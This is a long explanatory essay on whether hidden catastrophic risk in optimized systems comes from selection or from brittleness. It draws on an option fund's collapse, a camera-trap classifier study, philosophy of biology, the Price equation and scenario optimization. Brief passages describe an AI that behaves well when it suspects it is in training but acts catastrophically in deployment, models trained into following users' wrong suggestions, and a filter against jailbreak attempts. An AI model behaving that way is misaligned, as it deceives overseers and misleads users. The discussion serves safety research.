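# Hidden catastrophic risk in trained systems: telling selection from ordinary brittleness

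## Two explanations for a rare disaster

Many systems are ranked or adjusted by a number before they come into use. Training adjusts a neural network to raise a reward, a company picks one model out of several by its test results, and investors move money towards managers with good returns. Hidden catastrophic risk is a weakness that this number does not reveal and that later causes a very large loss. There are two possible explanations for the weakness. The ranking or training may have favoured it, because systems that carried the risk scored better as long as nothing went wrong. Or the system may simply be brittle, so that it fails in a situation unlike those it was tried on, and the weakness never improved its score. Finance is a good candidate for favoured risk, and image recognition for brittleness.

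### An option fund and an image classifier

LJM, a Chicago investment firm, ran funds that sold options, mostly puts, tied to the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The buyer of a put pays up front, and in return the seller must buy at an agreed level even if the market has fallen below it. LJM set those levels well below the current market, so the options usually expired worthless and the firm kept the money. The *Complaint* (2021) filed by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) against the firm and its two portfolio managers likens the business to insurance. The mildest version of the strategy aimed to return 8 to 12 percent a year. Assets grew from about $450 million in February 2016 to about $1.3 billion two years later. Then the index fell by more than 6 percent over two trading days, and the funds lost more than $1 billion, about 80 percent of their value. This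 is the SEC's account, and the defendants agreed to final judgments in June 2025 without admitting or denying the allegations (SEC, 2025).

In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) reported that a commercial recognition service correctly labelled a cow in a pasture with 99 percent confidence but missed a cow on a beach. They then measured this weakness using pictures from camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by an animal's heat or movement. They trained a classifier on pictures from ten places in the American Southwest, then tested it on pictures taken on other days at those places and on pictures from nine new places. When a picture contained an animal, the classifier misidentified it 19 percent of the time at the familiar places and 41 percent of the time at the new ones. The overall mix of species was similar, so a change of animals probably does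 not explain the gap. Scenery alone does not seem to explain it either, because the error rate still rose from 8 to 20 percent when they cropped the pictures to the animal, which removes most of the background.

Both cases have an *optimizer*, either investors ranking funds or training adjusting a classifier, and a *score*, the number it uses to do so. The optimizer computes the score on a finite sample of situations, such as two years of trading days or 13,553 training pictures. The *tail* of a distribution is its rare, extreme outcomes, and a finite sample may hold few of them or none. Such a sample can mislead badly, as LJM's published "worst case" for its mutual fund shows. According to the SEC, the firm's risk officer took the fund's worst day so far, a loss of about 9 percent, doubled it and rounded up to 20 percent.

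*Exposure* is the probability of a disaster multiplied by the loss it would cause. A fund with a 1 percent chance each month of losing 80 percent of its value has an exposure of 0.8 percent a month. The *premium* is the extra score a system earns from its exposure as long as no disaster occurs. (Option traders use the same word for the price of an option, and at LJM the two were nearly the same money.) Suppose the fund earns an extra 0.5 percent a month for bearing its risk. On average, taking the risk loses the fund about 0.3 percent a month, but about 79 percent of two-year records would contain no crash and show only the gain.

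In real markets, option sellers have been able to collect a sizeable premium. *Option Strategies*, a study of such trades, cites Coval and Shumway's 2001 finding that selling straddles returned 3.15 percent a week in their sample. A straddle pairs a put with an option that pays when the market rises. The trade's Sharpe ratio, a standard measure of return relative to volatility, was more than double the stock market's. But a Sharpe ratio is itself a score on a finite sample, and a sample with too few crashes would make the trade look better than it is. The classifier gets no comparable reward for failing to recognize cows on beaches.

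### Four causes of the same visible event

To an outsider who sees a good record and then a ruinous loss, four different histories look alike.

The exposure may have been *selected for*, meaning that it raised the score. Much in the complaint against LJM fits this. Options were cheap in late 2017 because markets were calm. The SEC alleges that from October of that year, the managers sold more puts, held fewer protective options for each one they sold, and set the agreed levels closer to the market. These changes brought in more income but increased the losses a crash would cause. In its own reports, the firm projected how much the mutual fund would lose if the index fell 5 percent while implied volatility, the size of future price swings implied by option prices, rose by half. The projected loss rose from 18.6 percent at the start of October to 61.4 percent by the end of January. The risk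 officer recommended cutting back, but the owner refused because that meant booking losses and probably a negative quarter.

The exposure may instead have been a *by-product*, a property that spreads only because it accompanies something that raises the score. The SEC attributes the growth of LJM's assets to a marketing story about careful risk control. If that story attracted the money, then exposure spread across investors' portfolios because it came with good salesmanship, and a firm with the same salesmen and a safe strategy might have grown just as fast. Both explanations can be true at once, because there were two optimizers. The managers chose positions by return, and investors chose managers partly by what the managers told them. The classifier's failure may also be a by-product. If cows in the training pictures mostly stand on grass, then treating grass as a sign of cows raises the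 score, and failing to recognize cows on beaches is a side effect.

A weakness can also be neutral, meaning that it has no benefit and isn't tied to anything useful, and stay hidden because the sample was too small to show it. A model that fails in one situation out of 10,000 has about a 90 percent chance of a perfect result on a test of 1,000. If it is then used in a million situations from the same source, about a hundred failures should follow. These failures result from more use, without any change in the kind of data, though engineers who see a well-tested system fail often blame "distribution shift", the idea that the new data differ in kind from the old.

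Finally, the world may have changed in kind, as it did when Beery and colleagues moved to new cameras. A larger sample from the ten old places would still contain no pictures from the nine new ones. This explanation fits LJM badly. The firm's software tested the portfolios every day against historical shocks, including the 2008 credit crisis and the "flash crash" of 2010, so a sudden fall in the market was not a new kind of event.

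*Brittleness* here means failure in situations unlike those in the sample, from a weakness that did not raise the score. It covers both neutral flaws that a small sample missed and failures in a changed world. The boundary with selection is not sharp, because selection for exposure to disaster also depends on a thin sample. Exposure raises the score only while disasters are missing from the sample or too few to cancel the gain. The difference is that this gain leads the optimizer to favor the riskier candidate, while a neutral flaw does not affect its choice.

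### Selection of and selection for

The distinction between a selected property and a by-product comes from the philosophy of biology. The philosopher Elliott Sober explained it in 1984 with a child's toy. *From Toys to Games* (Luque, 2016) describes the toy as four stacked platforms, each with narrower holes than the one above. Balls of different sizes start at the top, and after some shaking only the smallest have reached the bottom, all of which happen to be green. There has been selection *of* green balls, but selection *for* small size only, because a large green ball would have stuck and a small red one would have fallen through.

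According to Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, there is selection for a trait when having it causes organisms to survive and reproduce better, and selection of a trait when organisms that have it do better on average than those that lack it, whatever the reason. For funds and models, the score takes the place of survival. There is selection for exposure if raising exposure alone raises the score. If high scorers merely tend to carry more exposure, that establishes only selection of it. A survey which finds that the best-performing funds are also the riskiest therefore doesn't show whether there was selection for exposure.

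The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that nature provides no basis for distinguishing a trait that was selected for from one that merely accompanies it. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise. Every animal that has one trait has the other, and natural selection has no mind with which to prefer pumping to thumping. Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini concluded that no claim of selection for one but not the other could be true. Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, replied that these are ordinary causal claims that experiments can test. One could muffle the noise without changing the pumping, or stop the pumping and keep the noise, and see which change harms the animal. Geneticists do something similar when they disable one of two genes that always occur together. A harmful gene can also spread because it sits close to a useful one on the chromosome, which biologists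 call genetic hitchhiking, and a hidden weakness can spread as a by-product in much the same way.

Sober's reply seems right, and it is easier to apply to artificial systems than to animals. An experimenter can copy a model or a portfolio, alter its exposure and recompute its score. Removing the exposure from LJM's portfolio would probably also remove most of its income, because buyers of puts pay the seller to take over their losses. The cow classifier might well be different, since it could perhaps learn to recognize cows on beaches and still do as well as before on pastures.

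Luque objects instead that the toy makes selection look like a filter. Suppose ten healthy birds land on a rich island, and one pair digests food twice as fast as the others and so breeds faster. Every bird leaves offspring and none dies early, yet there is clearly selection for fast digestion. The point also applies outside biology, where LJM's assets nearly tripled in two years without any rival fund having to close. Training is even less like the toy, because a network changes at every step, unlike the balls. Sober's definition can be extended to training if we compare the slightly different networks that a training step could produce and ask which difference raised the score.

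### Why average performance says little about the tail

AI researchers approached this problem through training. In 2016 Paul Christiano, who later founded the Alignment Research Center, proposed a model of learning with catastrophes, which are events so bad that nobody is willing to let them happen even once. An agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 in each of a series of episodes. Christiano judges it by both the probability of a catastrophe and the total reward if there is none. Average reward alone would not be enough. Because the reward is bounded, a catastrophe in one episode out of a million lowers the average by at most a millionth, and a learner could easily make that up with a tiny improvement elsewhere.

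Christiano's model also includes a judge who can tell whether a record of events is catastrophic, even if the events never happened. This allows a form of adversarial training in which an adversary invents situations where the agent would do something catastrophic, and training penalises the agent for what it does in them. Christiano saw serious problems with this method and did not expect it to work alone.

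The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from 2024, addresses those problems. Its example is an AI engineering assistant that must never propose something like a doomsday device. Training usually maximises average performance, which does not necessarily limit the probability of such an event. Adversarial training helps only with the inputs testers find. Users may stumble on others, or search for them with more resources than the testers had. An intelligent system might also behave well whenever it suspects it is in training. If catastrophic inputs are rare enough, even billions of samples may contain none. The center's researchers therefore want to estimate the probability of catastrophe without first finding an input that causes one.

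In a footnote, the Alignment Research Center adds a version of the argument from time. Even if a system cannot tell training from deployment, it usually spends far longer deployed. A malign system could therefore act catastrophically with a small constant probability, low enough to avoid a disaster during training but high enough to make one likely eventually. The Center's reasons to distrust a clean record hold whether training favoured the risk, carried it along as a by-product or did not affect it.

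### What turns on the answer

The remedies differ, though. More varied training data is the natural remedy to try for brittleness, and a study of camera-trap pictures suggests that it can work. Fergus (2026), in *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure*, tested four models on 31,131 pictures from Kenya, Namibia and Malawi. The best model named the species correctly in 90 percent of the pictures, although none of its training data came from those countries. It uses a general animal detector, trained on millions of images from many projects, to find the animal, and a second network to name it. Two models that learned both tasks from regional data alone were correct in about 55 percent of the pictures and failed to find any animal in about a quarter. The best model differed from these two in design as well as in the breadth of its training data, so the comparison cannot show how much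 of the gain came from variety.

A more varied sample is a less dependable remedy when the optimizer favours exposure. In principle, a sample with enough crashes would make the risk lower the score, but crashes are scarce, and the optimizer would still favour any risks the sample left out. Changing what the score measures is more reliable, for instance by deducting an estimate of the exposure from the return. LJM had information about its exposure. The SEC alleges that on nearly every trading day from late 2016 to early 2018, the firm's stress tests showed possible losses above the worst case it gave investors, and on many occasions losses near or above the whole value of the funds. The portfolio managers could see those figures in a spreadsheet, while investors compared the funds on their returns and a stated worst-case loss of 20 percent.

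## What selection predicts and brittleness does not

Investors who compare funds by past returns will tend to choose exposed ones. The strength of this tendency depends on how long the records are, how selective the investors are and how well the exposure pays. A small numerical model quantifies this and shows what would differ if the hidden weakness were ordinary brittleness.

### A thousand strategies

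Suppose an optimizer compares 1,000 strategies. Before any premium or crash, each scores zero per period on average, with random noise whose standard deviation is 1. A hundred of them are exposed, meaning they earn a premium of 0.1 per period but have a 1-in-1,000 chance per period of a crash that loses 500. Their exposure, the expected loss from crashes, is 0.5 per period, so in the long run each loses 0.4 per period on average. The optimizer ranks all 1,000 by average score so far and keeps the top ten.

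After 200 periods, the noise in each strategy's average has fallen to 1/√200, or about 0.071. The premium is still 0.1, so the exposed strategies now have an advantage of 0.1/0.071, or 1.41 standard deviations. About 82 of them have had no crash, since 0.999^200 is about 0.82. One crash lowers a strategy's average by 500/200 = 2.5, or about 35 standard deviations, so the other 18 have virtually no chance of being selected.

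Ten strategies win if the cutoff is 2.755 standard deviations above zero. An ordinary strategy reaches it by luck with probability 0.0029, so about 2.6 of the 900 win. An exposed strategy without a crash needs only 2.755 − 1.414 = 1.341 standard deviations of luck, which has probability 0.090, so about 7.4 of the 82 win. Exposed strategies were 10 percent of the candidates but are about 74 percent of the winners.

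The same steps give the results for other sample lengths:

| Periods | Head start from the premium (standard deviations) | Exposed strategies without a crash, of 100 | Exposed share of winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.7 | 95 | 38% |
| 200 | 1.4 | 82 | 74% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 37 | 99% |
| 2,000 | 4.5 | 14 | 99% |
| 3,000 | 5.5 | 5 | 50% |
| 5,000 | 7.1 | 0.7 | 7% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.005 | 0.5% |

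The shares are exact only for a very large population with these proportions. With ten places to fill, results vary from run to run, and the average share at 2,000 periods would be closer to 95 percent, because sometimes too few exposed strategies have avoided a crash to fill all ten.

A longer sample helps the exposed strategies at first, because it removes noise that was hiding the premium. As the sample grows further, fewer of them avoid a crash. About 14 get through 2,000 periods without one, still enough to fill ten places, but only five get through 3,000. By 10,000 periods the typical exposed strategy has crashed ten times. A strategy that had crashed only once would still rank near the top, because the crash would have lowered its average by 0.05 per period while the premium raised it by 0.1. Such strategies are very rare, and they make up most of the remaining 0.5 percent.

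All this assumes that each strategy crashes independently, but funds that sell puts on the same index crash together. With shared crashes, there is an 82 percent chance that 200 periods contain no crash, in which case exposed strategies take about 79 percent of the places. If there is a crash, they take none. In a single market, exposure would therefore build up until a crash removed it all at once.

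### What the premium does

Without the premium, and with everything else unchanged, the exposed strategies make up 82 of the 982 that have not crashed after 200 periods, and about 8 percent of the winners. After 2,000 periods their share is about 1.5 percent. Selection works against exposure, slightly at first and more strongly as the sample grows. Rarity alone is therefore not enough for selection to favour a hidden risk, which must also earn a premium.

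The premium doesn't have to be large. At 200 periods, a premium of about 0.005 per period, roughly a twentieth of the one in the model, would make up for the places lost to crashes, and anything higher would tilt selection towards exposure. The size of the disaster hardly matters. If a crash caused a loss of 5,000 instead of 500, exposure would be ten times as large, but the exposed strategies would still take 74 percent of the places after 200 periods. This is because a crash of either size keeps a strategy from being selected, and a strategy that hasn't crashed has the same score in both cases.

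Now suppose 100 of the strategies have a brittle trait instead, one that earns nothing and causes failure only in situations that never occur in the sample. These strategies have the same distribution of scores as the rest, so their expected share of the winners is 10 percent, whether the sample covers 200 periods or 10,000 and whether the optimizer keeps half of the candidates or one in a thousand. By chance, three or more of ten winners will have the trait about 7 percent of the time, and seven or more will have it less than once in 100,000 tries. If a neutral flaw can cause failures within the sample, it behaves like exposure without a premium, and its expected share of the winners falls.

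### Measuring selection with the Price equation

The model has winners and losers, but many optimizers shift weight gradually, as investors do when they move money between funds. A formula from evolutionary biology covers both cases. George Price, a former chemist and science journalist, published it in 1970, and Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, gives a short derivation. Let z be the amount of some trait in each member of a population, and let w be the member's relative fitness, the factor by which its share of the population grows. Shares always add up to one, so w averages one. Then

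change in the average of z = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)

The covariance is the part due to selection. It is positive when members with more of the trait increase their share of the population. The second term, called transmission, is the fitness-weighted average change in the trait within each member or between parent and offspring.

In the model, z is 1 for an exposed strategy and 0 for any other. A winner's share of the population goes from one in 1,000 to one in ten, so its w is 100, and every loser's is 0. After 200 periods the covariance is 0.74 − 0.10 = 0.64. Strategies do not change, so the transmission term is zero and selection accounts for the whole rise in the exposed share. Price also showed that the covariance equals the variance of the trait times the slope of a straight line fitted to fitness against the trait. Here the average w is 7.4 among exposed strategies and 0.29 among the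 others, and the slope is the difference, 7.1. The variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so the product is again 0.64. The expected covariance for the brittle trait is zero.

For funds, w would be the growth in a fund's share of all invested money. The covariance would measure how much investors moved money towards funds with more exposure. LJM's alleged decision to sell more puts in late 2017 would fall under transmission, because the fund itself changed. So a small covariance across funds would not rule out selection for exposure inside a fund.

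In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) treated a language model's possible answers as the population that training acts on. In the kind of reinforcement learning they studied, the model produces several answers to each question, and an update makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. Relative fitness is the factor by which an update changes an answer's probability. In one experiment, they trained a small model on multiple-choice arithmetic with a user's suggested answer in the prompt, and rewarded only correct answers. The suggestion was right in 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 percent of the questions, depending on the run. On 512 test questions with wrong suggestions, models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong one, while the suggestions had almost no effect on models trained at 10 and 25 percent. The summed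 covariances came within 0.033 of the measured change in every condition.

In another experiment, Soubki and colleagues followed 15 internal features of a model over 20 updates on arithmetic word problems. Features associated with correct answers at the start generally grew stronger, those associated with wrong answers generally weakened, and the predicted changes correlated with the measured ones at 0.98. The method therefore works on real training runs, but it needs both the old and the new version of the model and does not forecast where training will go.

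### What a covariance leaves open

The Price equation holds whatever the cause of the covariance. Critics have compared it to a footballer's explanation that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner accepts that it predicts nothing by itself but values it as a general definition of selection. Frank (2026) argues in *Causal attribution by the chain rule* that a decomposition of this kind only describes a change, and that causal claims require further assumptions about what would have happened otherwise. In Sober's terms, a positive covariance shows selection of exposure, but not selection for it.

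In a simulation by Soubki and colleagues, each of 8,192 question-and-answer pairs had a hidden quality, which determined the chance of a reward, and a trait, which had no effect on that chance. Training increased the trait when it was more common among good answers and reduced it when it was more common among bad ones. The trait was only a by-product, yet the equation tracked it as closely as it tracked the habit of following suggestions.

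Training probably selected for the habit of following suggestions. The paper calls both traits hitchhikers, but its definition covers any trait that the reward does not explicitly target, even one that increases reward. A small model that often gets the sum wrong earns more reward by following a suggestion that is right half the time than by guessing among four options. When suggestions were right 25 percent of the time, which is no better than guessing, the habit did not spread. The habit is risky because it fails when the suggestions are bad.

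Biologists try to separate the two by regression. In a method that Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold introduced in 1983, they regress fitness on several traits at once. With exposure z and ability a, the covariance splits into two parts:

Cov(w, z) = b₁ × Var(z) + b₂ × Cov(a, z)

Here b₁ is the slope of fitness on exposure with ability held fixed, and b₂ is the slope on ability with exposure held fixed. The first part estimates direct selection on exposure, and the second is indirect selection on exposure through its correlation with ability. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) applies the same split to learning algorithms, with a model's parameters in place of traits.

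The split can be wrong if the list of traits is incomplete. Svensson (2023), in *Phenotypic selection in natural populations*, reviews forty years of such studies and the objections to them. A male bird in good condition may grow a long tail and also win more mates, so that tail length predicts mating success without contributing to it. Adding condition to the regression reduces this bias, but only if condition can be measured. *Evolutionary stasis of a heritable morphological trait in a wild fish population* notes that any unmeasured factor, genetic or environmental, can cause the same bias if it correlates with both the trait and fitness.

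In 1982 Malte Andersson cut the tail feathers of some male long-tailed widowbirds in Africa and glued them onto others. The males with lengthened tails had more mating success. Their general condition could not explain the difference, because Andersson had changed only the tails. Soubki and colleagues use the same bird to illustrate a trait that does not itself help its bearer, which is hard to reconcile with this result.

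### Whatever wins is overrated

Selection can also make later results look bad even when there is no hidden risk. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that if we estimate the value of several options and take the one with the highest estimate, we should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased, because the highest estimate is likely to be one with an upward error. The paper's simplest example, which EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse* reproduces, has three options that are all worth zero and estimates with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average.

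The curse weakens when the options' true values differ, because the chooser then often picks the best option. With true values one unit apart, the chooser does so 73 percent of the time. But the curse weakens less than Smith and Winkler first reported, because their simulation contained an error. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, raised the expected disappointment in that case from 0.22 to 0.54.

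In the model of 1,000 strategies, the curse affects all the winners. After 200 periods the ordinary winners show an average score of about 0.22 per period, though their true value is zero. The exposed winners show about 0.23, though their true value is −0.4. A drop in a winner's later performance is therefore not by itself evidence of exposure. Retesting the winners on another 200 periods would not usually reveal the exposed ones either. Each has an 82 percent chance of avoiding a crash again, and if it does, it will still earn its premium and average about 0.1, while the ordinary winners lose their earlier luck and fall back to about zero. Smith and Winkler recommend correcting for the curse with Bayesian methods, which pull each estimate towards what one expected beforehand. But pulling in all the scores by the same proportion does not change their order, so the exposed strategies still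 win.

The curse also differs in how it changes with sample size. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, let language models rewrite their own instructions and keep a new version if it scored better on a fixed set of questions. The final score exceeded accuracy on separate questions by 13 to 20 percentage points when the set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. This overestimation shrank as the sample grew, whereas exposure among the winners should increase at first.

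### Four predictions and their imitators

Selection for exposure leads to four predictions. The table compares them with the predictions for exposure that merely accompanies ability and for a brittle trait with no link to the score.

| Observation | Exposure selected for | By-product of ability | Brittle trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with score in a sample without disasters | Positive | Positive | None |
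| Harder selection, at equal ordinary performance | Trait increases | Little or no increase | No change |
| Larger sample from the same source | Rise, then collapse | Rise, then collapse | No change |
| Disaster added to the sample | Trait disappears, and the ordinary score falls by the premium | Trait disappears, and the ordinary score falls only if ability goes with it | Trait disappears at little or no cost |

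The correlation between exposure and returns is the easiest prediction to check, but also the easiest for other causes to produce. If exposure in the model earned nothing, but the exposed strategies happened to earn 0.1 more per period from their ordinary business, every number in the first table would stay the same. This could happen in practice if firms let their most successful managers take the largest risks. Differences in ability can also hide selection for exposure. If weak managers sell puts to keep up with strong ones, exposure may show no correlation with returns even though it raises the returns of everyone who takes it on.

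*Selection pressure* is how strongly the optimizer selects for a high score. It rises when the optimizer compares more candidates, keeps fewer of them or trains longer. At 200 periods, the exposed share of the winners is 15 percent if the optimizer keeps the best half of the candidates, 39 percent if it keeps the best tenth, 74 percent for the best hundredth and 90 percent for the best thousandth. Stronger selection also finds more capable candidates, along with any other traits that come with capability. The comparison therefore needs a *matched baseline*, a system with the same ordinary performance that did not undergo the selection.

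Ordinary performance must exclude the premium here. If an investigator matched winners to other candidates from the same pool by their true average in disaster-free periods, premium included, the winners would show almost no extra exposure, even if the premium were the only reason they won. Apart from luck and crashes, exposure affected the optimizer's choice only through that average, so matching on it removes the effect the investigator is looking for.

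Harm can also grow with selection pressure when the score is a poor measure of what people want, which is known as Goodhart's law. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reviews work on how this depends on the error, the gap between the score and the true goal. If extreme errors are rare compared with extreme true values, harder selection keeps helping. As extreme errors become more common, harder selection first stops helping and then does damage, in the worst case without limit. This requires no rare disaster or premium. One common form of selection, generating n answers and keeping the highest-scoring one, may be fairly safe from the worst case. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves, under some assumptions, that it does not lead to severe failures of this kind for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards. Matching on ordinary performance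 helps here too, because this damage should usually show in ordinary situations, while exposure to a crash does no harm until the crash happens.

The rise and collapse with sample size is more distinctive, but Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) found a similar curve without any hidden risk in *When More Selection Is Worse*. They simulated 50 firms, about half of them skilled, each with its own constant level of luck. In every period, new firms replaced the worst-performing tenth. When luck came from a distribution with very long tails, the skilled share rose at first and then fell back to about half. Only firms with extreme results last a hundred periods, and extreme results come mostly from extreme luck. A weakness that came with skill would also become more common and then less common.

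A collapse caused by disasters differs from that curve in two ways. The skilled share in the simulation by Denrell and colleagues returned to its starting level, whereas exposure in the model falls far below its own, from 10 percent to 0.5 percent. The timing of a collapse caused by disasters also depends on how often crashes occur. In the model it comes at around 2,300 periods, when fewer than ten exposed strategies still have a clean record, and it would come about ten times later if crashes were ten times rarer. But exposure that accompanies ability collapses on the same schedule, so the pattern cannot show why exposure was common among the earlier winners. Reliance on a shortcut, such as the cow classifier's use of grass, should rise and never collapse, because more pictures from the same pastures contain no beaches. When disasters are very rare, few samples will be long enough to show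 the collapse.

Including the disaster in the sample is a more direct test of the premium. Suppose the model's optimizer deducts the average cost of crashes, 0.5 per period, from every exposed strategy. After 200 periods, the exposed strategies are almost six standard deviations behind, and practically none of them win. The winners' average disaster-free score also loses the roughly 0.07 per period that the premium had added (74 percent of 0.1).

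A fall in the ordinary score can have other causes. If exposed strategies are more capable, an optimizer that discards them loses their ability too. A classifier that has to learn about cows on beaches may rely less on grass and do slightly worse on pastures. A small network may do worse at familiar tasks because it has more to learn. An experiment can avoid these problems by changing only the exposure of a given system, as Andersson did with the tail feathers. The disaster-free score should then fall by the premium if exposure was selected for, and stay the same if exposure was a by-product of ability.

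## How large the selection effect should be and what fresh test sets found

A system optimized on a sample tends to do worse in new situations, even ones from the same source. For one class of engineering problems, a formula gives the exact size of this effect, which can be large. Neural networks fall outside that class, so researchers have rebuilt the test sets of well-known benchmarks and measured how far accuracy fell. Most of the fall seems to come from differences between the old and new data. But selection on very small samples has inflated scores by ten points or more.

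### The cheapest design that passes every test

Suppose an engineer has 1,000 simulated storm surges and wants the lowest sea wall that would hold back all of them. That wall is as high as the highest surge. A new surge from the same source is as likely as any of the others to be the highest of the 1,001, so the probability that it comes over the wall is 1/1,001, or about 0.1 percent.

Most designs have more than one adjustable quantity. Giuseppe Calafiore, Marco Campi and Simone Garatti developed a theory for them, the scenario approach. The engineer draws N scenarios at random and adjusts d quantities to find the cheapest design that works in every scenario. The problem must be convex, which means, roughly, that a blend of two designs that work in a scenario also works in it. Let V be the probability that the finished design fails in a new scenario from the same source. Calafiore (2016),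 in *On Repetitive Scenario Design*, gives the central result. For any failure rate ε,

P(V > ε) ≤ Σ C(N, i) × εⁱ × (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed over i = 0, 1, …, d − 1

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i scenarios out of N. The right-hand side is the probability of fewer than d heads in N tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability ε. The bound holds whatever the distribution of scenarios. It becomes an equality when the problem is "fully supported", meaning that exactly d of the scenarios keep the cost up, so that dropping any one of them would allow a cheaper design. A convex problem never has more than d such scenarios.

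In a fully supported problem, V averages d/(N + 1), by the same reasoning as for the sea wall. If one of N + 1 scenarios is set aside at random and the design is optimized for the rest, the design fails in the missing scenario exactly when that scenario is one of the d whose removal from the full problem would improve the optimum. The chance of that is d/(N + 1). With 1,000 scenarios, the expected failure rate is 0.1 percent for one adjustable quantity and 5 percent for 50, even though the design has passed all 1,000 tests and the distribution has not changed.

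By contrast, if a design that the engineer settled on before seeing the scenarios failed 5 percent of the time, its chance of passing all 1,000 tests would be 0.95^1000, or about 5 in 10^23. A clean record therefore lets the engineer conclude, with 95 percent confidence, that such a fixed design fails less than 0.3 percent of the time. The same record is no evidence about the optimized design, because the optimizer only considered designs that passed. With 50 adjustable quantities, the optimized design's failure rate almost certainly lies between 3 and 7 percent.

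The optimized design is weaker because safety margins cost money and the optimizer removes them wherever no sampled scenario requires them. The saving is a premium earned through exposure to extra failures, so this is selection for exposure. Someone who noticed only that the design fails in new situations might well call it brittle.

Engineers can compensate with more scenarios. If they accept only a one-in-10^12 chance of wrongly passing a design that fails more than 0.1 percent of the time, a fixed design must pass about 27,600 tests. For an optimized design with 50 adjustable quantities, a slightly conservative formula in Calafiore's paper gives about 153,000 scenarios. Calafiore proposes a method that takes less computation, in which the engineer optimizes the design on fewer scenarios, checks it separately, and starts again with new scenarios if it fails. Even if each attempt has only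 a 60 percent chance of producing an acceptable design, a perfect check would almost certainly pass one within 23 attempts, and after 1.67 attempts on average.

V measures how often a design fails, regardless of the damage. Geng and Xie (2019), in *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part I)*, point out that a limit on V amounts to a limit on value at risk, a financial measure of the loss that a portfolio exceeds only with some small probability. Neither limit restricts the size of the losses beyond that point. For example, if a sea wall fails in one surge out of 1,000, that failure may let in some spray or flood a town.

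The theory also assumes that the design does not influence which scenarios occur. *Performative Scenario Optimization* (Zhu and Han, 2026) drops this assumption. Its example is a filter that blocks attempts to talk a language model out of its safeguards. Attackers adapt to each new filter, so Zhu and Han draw fresh scenarios after every change and optimize again. They prove that under certain conditions the filter and the attacks stabilize. Until then, both selection and the changing distribution of scenarios can cause failures.

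### Why neural networks fall outside the formula

Training a neural network is not a convex problem, and without convexity the number of adjustable quantities no longer limits how closely a system can fit its sample. For example, a rule that labels points on a line by the sign of a sine wave has only one adjustable quantity, the frequency, yet it can reproduce any set of labels on any number of suitably placed points.

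Image classifiers also tend to have far more parameters (d) than training pictures (N). The formula guarantees nothing when d is larger than N, but such classifiers often do well on new pictures from the same source. Training also differs from scenario design in that it lowers an average error without requiring success in every case.

The number of different networks that training could produce in practice probably matters more than the number of parameters. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) make this argument about choosing models by their test results in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* Researchers test only networks that they trained by similar methods on the same data and that fit those data well. If there are few such networks, or they are very similar, luck may account for little of any network's score. The scenario formula therefore neither predicts nor rules out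 a 5 percent failure rate for a network.

### An asset that leads by luck

An optimizer can do much more damage when nothing limits the size of its bets. Kondor and Varga-Haszonits (2008), in *Feasibility of Portfolio Optimization under Coherent Risk Measures*, studied an investor who looks for the portfolio with the smallest worst-case loss in a sample of past returns. Their simplest case has two assets and two periods. Say asset A returned 3 percent and then 1 percent, while asset B returned 2 percent and then lost 1 percent. A was ahead both times, so the investor can gain by selling borrowed units of B and putting the proceeds into A:

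| Position, as a multiple of the investor's capital | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in A | +3% | +1% |
| 10 in A, 9 borrowed in B | +12% | +19% |
| 100 in A, 99 borrowed in B | +102% | +199% |

The worst result in the sample keeps improving as the position grows, so there is no best portfolio and the optimizer increases the position without limit. A may have beaten B in the sample only by luck, in which case the apparent arbitrage, a profit without risk, is not real. If A returned 1 percent in the next period and B returned 3 percent, the largest position in the table would lose 197 percent of the investor's capital.

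Such samples are common when there are many assets and little data. For a family of distributions that includes the normal, the probability that a best portfolio exists with N assets and T periods equals the chance of getting at least N − 1 heads in T − 1 tosses of a fair coin. With two assets and two periods, that probability is one half. With 50 assets and 60 periods, there is practically never a best portfolio, because some combination of assets beats another in every period. With 50 assets and 100 periods, 42 percent of samples have no best portfolio, but with 150 periods only about one in 100,000 do not.

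The investor in this example was trying to minimize risk. Kondor and Varga-Haszonits proved that the same thing can happen with any "coherent" risk measure, a class that satisfies four axioms and includes expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst few percent of cases. If one portfolio did at least as well as another in every sampled period and better in at least one, then buying more of the first and selling the second always lowers the measured risk. Variance, an older measure, does have a minimum whenever there are more periods than assets, although the estimate may be poor. Banning the sale of borrowed assets keeps positions finite, but the optimizer still buys as much as the rules permit of whatever happened to do best in that sample, and something else may do best in the next.

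*Estimation Error of Expected Shortfall* (Kondor, 2014) warned banking regulators, who were planning to adopt expected shortfall, about these false signals and described the American housing bubble as a large-scale example. Kondor's remedy is regularization, a group of statistical methods that bring in outside information or penalize extreme solutions. The result also limits a remedy that seemed promising for LJM, deducting an estimate of exposure from the return. An optimizer can defeat that deduction if the estimate comes from the same sample it has already searched.

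### Three parts of a drop in accuracy

Machine-learning researchers keep test data separate from training data so that a trained model is a fixed design when they test it. The model is no longer fixed in this sense when they use test results to choose between models, as they have done for years on popular benchmarks. Recht and colleagues looked for the effects of this practice by rebuilding the test sets of two image benchmarks, CIFAR-10, which has small pictures in ten categories, and ImageNet, which has larger pictures in 1,000 categories.

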